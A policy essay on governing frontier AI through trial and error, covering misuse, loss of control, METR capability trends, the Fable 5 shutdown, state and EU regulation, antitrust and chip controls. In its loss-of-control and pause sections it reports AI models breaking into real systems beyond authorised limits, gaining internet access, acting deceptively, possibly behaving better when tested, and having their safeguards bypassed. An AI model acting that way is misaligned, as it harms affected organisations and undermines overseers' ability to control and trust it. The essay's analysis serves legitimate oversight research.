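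It is hard to say how much the restriction achieved. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A head start for defenders also lasts only until another developer has a similar model. Anthropic chose to restrict the model, and *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal.

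Software belongs in the "bearable" column only while attacks don't hit many organizations at once. Thousands of hospitals and power companies may run the same program, and one flaw in it could disable them all together, just as one flood can disable both pumps in a reactor.

### Misuse in biology

Governments can't wait for biological attacks to find out which models are dangerous. After someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians in 2001, killing five people, the FBI took almost seven years to identify its main suspect. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, but if an attacker used a disease that does, the damage would be out of control long before an investigation finished.

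Tests can provide feedback much sooner. In an uplift trial, researchers give some volunteers a model and others only ordinary sources, then compare how well the two groups do on harmless laboratory tasks that a weapon-maker would also have to master. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that such trials have given worrying results and that the company has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. Anthropic responded with strong filters on biological questions. Developers can keep filters strict while they test, and relax them where the tests show little danger.

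The tests are incomplete because a trial with novices shows little about how much a model would help a trained biologist, and researchers can't ethically test the final steps of making a weapon.

The chance of correcting a mistake depends heavily on how a company releases its model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can tighten a filter the same afternoon. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. A company that publishes weights every few months may see each release as a small step, but nobody can recall the copies.

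### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Nothing that serious has happened, but there were smaller warning signs in 2026.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet, and in four cases they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes separate tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

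These errors were bearable, and people corrected some of what had gone wrong. The institute, for example, stopped providing internet access as standard in such tests. But feedback was slow, and one of the four break-ins, which happened in January, wasn't found until August. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Staff found it while collecting records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

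The cause of the errors was also unclear. If the network's configuration was to blame, the remedy is to fix it, but if the model was disposed to take actions it should have identified as forbidden, the remedy is to change its training. Mowshowitz reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the configuration was the better explanation, and later retreated from the letter. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better.

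Simulation is Morone and Woodhouse's method for dangers of this kind, and AI companies already rely on it. They put a model in an invented situation where it could cheat or resist its operators, and watch what it does. But an AI model, unlike a flight simulator, may behave better if it detects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limits of its own case for safety, and also notes that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that training may only teach models to do well on the tests, and that researchers have no settled way of measuring the danger.

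In July 2026, METR reviewed the report's argument that misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

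This was a fairly light review based on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. METR's reason matters more than its verdict, because if models are safe only because they are weak, each improvement in their abilities leaves less reason to think they are safe.

### How far AI moves while a rule is on its way

METR tracks progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI systems can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the system should succeed half the time. If the horizon doubles every D months and a rule takes T months to make, the horizon will have grown by a factor of

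2^(T/D)

before the rule takes effect.

Using its current method, METR estimates growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so the doubling time, D, is 12 ÷ 3.32, or about 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate, which covered a longer period, was 7 months.

| Time until the rule takes effect | Growth if D is 3.6 months | Growth if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
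| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | 35-fold |

California's frontier AI transparency law took effect about a year after it was introduced, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force just over three years after it was proposed.

The formula also shows how early a government has to start. To have a rule in force when the horizon reaches a dangerous level, legislators must begin when the horizon is at 1/2^(T/D) of that level. If the process takes two years and the horizon grows at the faster rate, they would have to begin at 1 per cent of the dangerous level, when most voters would see nothing to worry about.

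They would also have trouble telling when they had reached that 1 per cent. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12.5 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the faster rate. In January Cotra had expected the best horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by early March thought that estimate was much too low.

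The rate of growth is easier to estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, so a year's growth would be between 8-fold and 13-fold instead of 10-fold. But a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. Governments therefore know roughly how fast they need to move, but not how much time they have. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was becoming even harder.

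A tenfold longer horizon doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous, and a duty to report serious accidents makes sense at any level of ability. But a fixed threshold can become obsolete in months. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model whose base model's final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

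Legislators can reduce T by passing a conditional rule in advance. If Congress decides today what developers must do once a model passes a certain test, regulators might need only three months to apply the rule. The horizon would then grow 1.8-fold before the rule was applied, instead of 100-fold.

Somebody still has to decide whether a model has passed the test, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this will be contentious. The company has set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, by which time the horizon would have doubled again at the faster rate. Outsiders also could not easily check the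 judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

### Pauses in 2026

Companies can act much faster than legislatures. On 20 September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, the company continually uses its strongest models to test the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

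Trial and error worked well here. The mistake did little harm, somebody noticed it, and the company fixed that particular weakness in 11 days. But the new system can only stop a job that somebody has decided to stop, so it would not have helped with a break-in that nobody discovered for seven months.

OpenAI also dropped the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters relayed a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in mid-November. The tests clearly influenced the release of a valuable product, which sceptics of company promises might not have expected. But if Cotra is right about the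 tests, outsiders can't be sure whether the company removed the deception or only the signs of it.

Anthropic announced a different kind of pause on 30 November, one not prompted by an accident. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the delay among several steps the company took on its own. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6 per cent of six weeks.

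The small figure is not surprising, since Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and the delay did not bind its rivals. It also measures only one benefit; six weeks of work on security might prevent a theft or expose a flaw in training, which could matter far more than three extra days. Still, a company acting alone can give itself time to fix its own mistakes, but it can give governments hardly any of the months or years they need.

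A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic had committed to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped those commitments in February 2026. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps a company correct bad rules, but under commercial pressure the company may also use it to drop rules it should keep.

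### Resilience and gradual policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the main case for treating AI much as governments treat other technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt inventions much more slowly than laboratories produce them. Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience over trying to prevent particular disasters. They would strengthen defences against attackers, such as software security and the screening of orders for genetic material, and collect better evidence before restricting the technology itself.

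They also expect ordinary trial and error to expose a badly behaved system early. A hospital, for example, would not let an AI system run its intensive care unit until the system had worked reliably on less important tasks. A system that misunderstood its instructions would fail at those tasks, where it would do little harm, and would not be given more important ones.

Much of this is persuasive for software flaws, where good defences work against attackers of every kind, and slow adoption does give hospitals and banks time to learn. Slow adoption protects AI companies much less, because they can use a new model in their own research before anyone outside has seen it. Engineers at some of these companies report that AI already writes most of the code for the next generation of systems. Because of this danger, METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier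 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A system could also behave well only when the stakes are low, and so pass every low-stakes trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release, but the reviews of 2026 suggest that developers can't yet measure it reliably.

### No second trial

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think trial and error stops working once an AI system could overpower humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers can make and correct mistakes before that point, but that afterwards their methods have to work in conditions they have never been able to test, and if the methods fail nobody will be left to try again. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground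 but may be unable to repair in space. They want an international agreement to stop the development of more powerful AI.

METR's October review gives this argument some support. If today's models are safe mostly because they can't do serious harm, their good record is weak evidence of how safe models will be once they can.

However, the line between systems that can't escape control and systems that can may be less sharp than the argument needs. Developers might build dozens of systems between one that could not escape and one that certainly could. Some of these would probably try and fail, as the systems in this year's break-ins were caught. Developers could learn from such partial failures, which the engineers of a space probe don't get, and could use trusted older models to watch newer ones.

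Even if AI improves in small steps, the steps may come quickly. Suppose that systems become dangerous enough to produce serious warning signs at one level of ability and impossible to stop at four times that level. If ability doubled every 3.6 months, people would have about seven months to notice the signs, agree on what they meant and act, which is about as long as Anthropic needed to find the January break-in.

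The remedy, a worldwide halt, would itself be a large and poorly understood change, a kind of change Braybrooke and Lindblom had no method for. It could delay medicines that would save many lives, and a country that cheated in secret might end up ahead. Governments could lift a mistaken halt later, which is an important advantage over a mistaken decision to continue, but they could not restore the lead that complying countries had lost. Winter and Bullock also think such a treaty has no realistic chance in the near future, which is a good reason to have another plan but doesn't reduce the danger.

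The disagreement is mainly about whether lessons from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, because people will give a system more responsibility only as it proves reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to fail at the crucial step. Experience in 2026 can't settle this, because every error so far has come from systems that people could still stop.

### Building the capacity to regulate first

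In April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a policy meant to make sense whichever side is right, which they call radical optionality. They argue that governments should avoid heavy restrictions for now but prepare to impose them competently if they become necessary.

The argument has four assumptions. Within ten years, AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows how it would do so or how best to respond. A technology with AI's military importance will eventually need some government oversight. And governments need years to build the ability to provide it, so they can't wait until the need is obvious.

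Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to require companies to report on their most capable models. Governments would also protect employees who disclose dangers, pay for independent evaluations, help to protect model weights from theft and recruit many more experts. Agencies could update the definition of a frontier model instead of having it fixed in law. Most of these measures would place little burden on developers. For example, the US government proposed and then abandoned a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

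They also warn against closing off options. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress had no federal rules to replace the states' rules, and it would probably have found the ban hard to undo, since only 27 bills became law in 2023.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in its budget. They would spend almost without limit, arguing that even a 5 per cent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. That argument is too broad, since it would support any project with a 5 per cent chance of helping, even two that worked against each other. It also offers no way to choose between projects when the experts they all need are scarce.

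Critics who fear regulation object that officials who are given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures give officials information rather than power, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use these to punish its opponents.

A more serious objection is that the strategy prepares governments to act but doesn't specify when they should. If the warnings are as ambiguous as METR found them, a well-staffed agency may know a great deal and still wait too long. Waiting can also destroy options, because a regulator that spends three years learning about dangerous models can't recall the weights that companies published in the meantime. On METR's faster trend, the horizon would be a thousand times longer by then. In a shorter essay in July, Bullock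 (2026) accepted that people confident that the dangers justify strict rules will think the strategy doesn't go far enough, but argued that they should still prefer it to current policy. They probably should, provided the preparations don't become an excuse for delaying the restrictions.

### Proposals on the shelf

Prepared officials also need proposals. Caleb Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, expects AI policy to change in sudden bursts, as the theory of punctuated equilibrium predicts. Space policy changed this way when the United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (July 2026), Watney argues that experts should work out proposals now, including the legal wording, so that legislators don't have to improvise in a crisis.

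Watney's title comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who doubted in 1955 that any master plan could make nuclear technology safe. Expert opinion on AI has changed quickly enough to make a master plan look unwise. According to Watney, safety researchers two or three years ago generally wanted developers to include AI safety research in models' training text. Many now want them to leave it out, because it can also teach models how to get round the safeguards. A law that had made the earlier advice compulsory might now be doing harm.

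But Watney does not think ordinary incrementalism will be fast enough. Governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and they may have only a few years to go through a similar process with AI. To save time, Watney suggests that two or three organisations pursue the same goal in different ways, as the Manhattan Project did. Watney would also create an independent body to investigate AI accidents and near misses. Such a body might have noticed sooner that several groups of testers were making similar mistakes with internet access.

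A proposal that is ready when a crisis comes may still be a bad one. Officials had wanted some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers for years before the attacks of September 2001, and Congress passed the law within seven weeks of the attacks. Legislators in a hurry may adopt whatever proposal is available, so critics need to examine the proposals before the crisis. The plan also depends on a crisis that frightens legislators into acting but leaves them able to act. A large cyberattack might meet both conditions, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first real loss of control would leave legislators unable to act.

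## Does bargaining over frontier AI correct its own errors?

A law that legislators pass in a hurry will contain mistakes. Lindblom expected bargaining among partisans to correct them, but this works only if someone notices the mistake and someone with power responds by improving policy. Each of the many partisans involved in governing frontier AI can do only part of this.

| Partisan | Can offer | Can block | Can reveal |
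|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Early access to models | Release of their own models | Test results and accidents |
| US federal agencies | Contracts and expert testing | Exports and, in practice, some releases | Secret evidence about threats |
| Congress | Money and legal certainty | Any federal law | Testimony under oath |
| US states | Laws that others can copy | Some practices within the state | How a rule works in practice |
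| Courts | A ruling that binds both sides | Unlawful rules and agreements | Company documents |
| European Union | A market of 450 million people | Sales in that market | Reports that its law requires |
| China | Restraint by its own developers | Any worldwide treaty | Dangers its developers find |
| Evaluators | Assurance that outsiders trust | Nothing directly | Flaws that developers missed |
| Campaign groups | Votes and publicity | Some bills | Harms that officials neglect |

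Much of the last column depends on the developers. According to Chatham House, regulators mostly lack the computing power to test the best models themselves, so they rely on companies' own reports or voluntary access. Evaluators usually see only what a company shows them. Rival companies have the skill and motive to look for faults, and one of them started the biggest dispute of 2026.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

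In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order that invited developers to submit new models for government review before release. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the version Trump signed on 2 June cut the review from a proposed 90 days to 30. The review was voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaimed any power to license models.

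A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. On 11 June Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials too.

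The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

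Amazon probably had not found a serious error. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of line with it.

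The government's best defence is that officials had a day to judge an unfamiliar danger and chose a measure they could reverse. They lifted it after 18 days. However, the measure also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair software flaws, and only some of them regained access on 26 June.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Suppose it stops one attacker a week and interrupts 10,000 honest programmers. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much damage the attacker would have done. The programmers had no part in the negotiations.

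In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) called the affair "vibe policymaking". Weeks later, the government had still not officially explained why it imposed or lifted the restrictions. OpenAI had also held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Bailey wanted agencies to have regular access to models before release, so they would have less reason to impose surprise restrictions. He also wanted more experts at CAISI, the federal testing centre, and a published rule about who decides, on what evidence and with what right of appeal.

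The companies have drafted part of such a rule. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are working on a scale that scores a way round a model's safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's discovery would apparently have scored low on the first measure. Bailey would attach a fixed government response to each level of severity. This would make officials more predictable, but the companies it would restrain are writing the scale, which covers only one kind of danger.

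In August, the government completed its own voluntary framework for testing models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found the same in mid-October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. If it did, foreign evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute might lose access. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that a coalition of left and right wanted the framework published, and that the government had left most open-source developers out of the preview.

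On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal requires companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of December.

Policy has therefore improved somewhat since June, because companies have promised earlier access and now have deadlines to meet. But the bargaining did much more to give the government a procedure than to make it open. The largest developers and the administration can each gain from a private understanding, and the people who might object do not know what it says. An official can still halt a release without explaining why. One person described this effect of the June order to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

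### State laws and federal pre-emption

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), who apply Lindblom's ideas to AI policy in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, report that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Many of these laws cover matters such as faked images, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Bailey reports that in July Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models.

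Companies that operate nationally would rather follow one set of rules, and the Trump administration has tried to give them one by removing state laws. In December 2025 it issued an order for a national AI policy. The Department of Justice then joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The campaign group EPIC has contested every such federal attempt, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

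An order cannot do as much as an act of Congress, which can pre-empt (override) state laws. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Leading House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

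Congress had still not enacted pre-emption by November. Lindblom blamed veto powers for slow reform, but here they have usefully protected the states' freedom to experiment. The December accord asks companies for something Illinois had required by law five months earlier. Illinois may not have caused this, since OpenAI had proposed yearly audits in June, but federal officials can now study its law as a working example.

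OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism" would use such examples. States would develop rules, and Congress would adopt the best ones nationally and then override state laws on the same risks. This would keep what the states had learned but stop them from learning more about those risks. Models could also change a great deal during a three-year freeze.

States make mistakes too. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Companies warned that they could not comply, and the state had time to postpone the law and then replace it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement may be easier to comply with, but that doesn't show that it protects people as well as the original would have.

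People can also point out a state's mistakes only if they know about them. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and examined 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom its AI systems may affect, but gives those people no right to enforce this. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty system may never learn of the error. The federal proposals would leave such systems to the states, so winning the fight over pre-emption would not help that person.

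The midterm elections have changed who will negotiate next. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and closer ties with Europe, but does not expect them to end the differences between states.

### Europe's new timetable

The EU already has a law covering all its members, the AI Act, and has had to correct it. The Act's strict rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The bodies writing the technical standards fell behind, so companies would have had to comply before they knew exactly how. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and national governments agreed to one. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery from August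 2028.

Companies and standards bodies found this error and lawmakers fixed it, though only just in time. Keeping a deadline that nobody could meet would have made little sense. But Chatham House also attributes Europe's retreat from strict rules to industry pressure, worries about growth and fear of an American backlash. Job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection, and they had much less influence over the decision than the companies did.

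The delay affects frontier developers less than it may seem, because the separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the new timetable kept them. Those duties were a late addition to the bill. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, says generative AI's sudden popularity in late 2022 largely caught European policymakers by surprise. They could still rewrite the bill then, but Schiff expects major updates to be harder now that it is law.

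### A lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

Rivals may need an agreement to slow down. Suppose that two companies would each gain 5 points if both paused for six months to work on safety. A company that paused alone would lose 10 points as customers left, and its rival would gain 8. Whatever the other does, each company does better by carrying on, so neither pauses. Both would pause if they could make a binding agreement.

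But the same numbers also fit a price-fixing cartel. Two shops that agree to charge more are both better off than if they compete, at their customers' expense. American antitrust law therefore lets a company watch its rivals and adapt to them, but generally forbids it to agree with them to limit competition. In Lindblom's terms, a company may adapt without seeking a response, but negotiation can be illegal. It is hard to tell whether a chief executive who says in public that the industry should slow down is informing voters or making rivals an offer.

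An agreement can be illegal even when its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. There is good reason to be suspicious of such justifications. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay the controls. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation.

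The subscribers think the error is a slowdown that would give them worse products, while some of the companies think the error is the race. The court can decide only whether the companies made an illegal agreement, so even a correct ruling would leave open the main policy question of whether slowing down would be wise.

The suit has not settled what companies may discuss with each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. OpenAI's June proposal also asked for legal certainty about sharing evaluation methods and lessons from accidents. The US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

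Guidance would probably be enough for sharing information about a dangerous flaw, since such sharing does little to limit competition. It is less suited to an agreement about the pace of development, which limits competition by design. Companies can avoid the problem by acting alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model, but then their rivals may overtake them. They can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, since American courts have long protected joint lobbying. A law takes longer than a private deal, but customers and other outsiders can argue against it before it takes effect.

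### Chips and distillation

The United States and China adjust to each other without an agreement. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting the chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

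Chinese companies have also made up for scarce chips by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September three US security agencies accused six of these companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. According to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique.

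Each government is correcting what it sees as a mistake, but they disagree about what the mistake is. When American officials close a gap in their controls, Chinese companies find another way to keep up. These moves can have a large effect. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad. By early December, Congress was considering even stricter controls.

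This is not coordination by Lindblom's definition, because neither side is trying to reduce the harm it does to the other. It might still make AI safer if slower Chinese progress led American developers to take more time. But it might equally speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and American controls will matter less once those efforts succeed. Neither government has to offer any safety measure in return for what it gets, so the bargaining does almost nothing about the dangers of the models themselves.

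### Should one authority decide?

The case for fragmented governance is that governments can try different rules, and that one government's mistake does not bind the others. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that AI governance is already fragmented, and that the important decisions increasingly occur where hospitals, banks and cities use AI. The case for fragmentation is persuasive for hospitals, because a faulty diagnostic system causes harm locally and other places can learn from it.

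The argument that bargaining corrects its own errors is less persuasive for a model that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten regulators each have a 90 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous model, and their judgements are independent.

| What the developer needs | Chance of stopping a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Approval from all ten regulators | Almost 100% |
| Approval from any one of the ten | 35% |
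| Approval from a single central regulator | 90% |

A company that wants to sell a chatbot throughout the United States must follow every state's law, which puts it close to the first row. A company that can publish its model's weights from whichever country allows it is in the second row. Fragmentation therefore protects people when authorities overlap, but leaves them exposed if developers can choose which authority to answer to.

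Overlap can also block safe models. If each of the ten regulators also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of safe models, at least one will reject a safe model 40 per cent of the time. The regulators may not be independent. If they all rely on the same company's report and it omits evidence of a danger, all ten may miss the danger.

In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht discusses related ideas for giving more people control of AI systems instead of focusing on a few well-controlled ones. Leicht concedes that these ideas are not a plan for preventing catastrophe in the way that reliable control of AI would be. The best defense of them is that people who keep their economic and political power will be better able to respond to unforeseen dangers, though this only helps if people survive the first mistake.

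Supporters of a central regulator can point out that it would be cheaper than many separate ones and could build up scarce expertise, two of the advantages Schiff takes from earlier work on centralised AI governance. It could also test models against secret intelligence that state and private evaluators lack. Even while disputing the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent legal process. OpenAI's proposal would let the federal testing centre only advise, so the leading developers disagree about how much power a central regulator should have.

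The June order is also the strongest evidence against a central regulator, because a single authority shut down a widely used product overnight on thin evidence. Schiff notes that decentralised institutions may be harder to capture. Chatham House adds that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. A regulator that depends on companies for its information can be too lenient as easily as too strict. The best answer to this objection is to make the regulator publish its reasons and let courts and outside experts challenge them. Critics could dispute the June order within hours because Anthropic knew roughly what Amazon had reported and showed the report to an outsider.

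Congress could also combine the two approaches by setting minimum rules and letting states go further. The federal government long regulated car pollution this way. It set standards, California could apply for permission to set stricter ones, and other states could copy California's. In 2025 Congress revoked several of those permissions, so the arrangement depends on national politicians continuing to accept it.

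No government can set minimum rules for the whole world, which is the best argument for a treaty. Chatham House thinks a treaty is very unlikely at present. The United States sees no reason to restrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights. A treaty without inspections might be worse than none if one side complied and the other cheated.

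Supporters can reply that interests change. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 article in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control. The two governments have also reached one narrow agreement on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either side to give up much, since neither wanted to hand over that decision, and neither can check whether the other is keeping its word.
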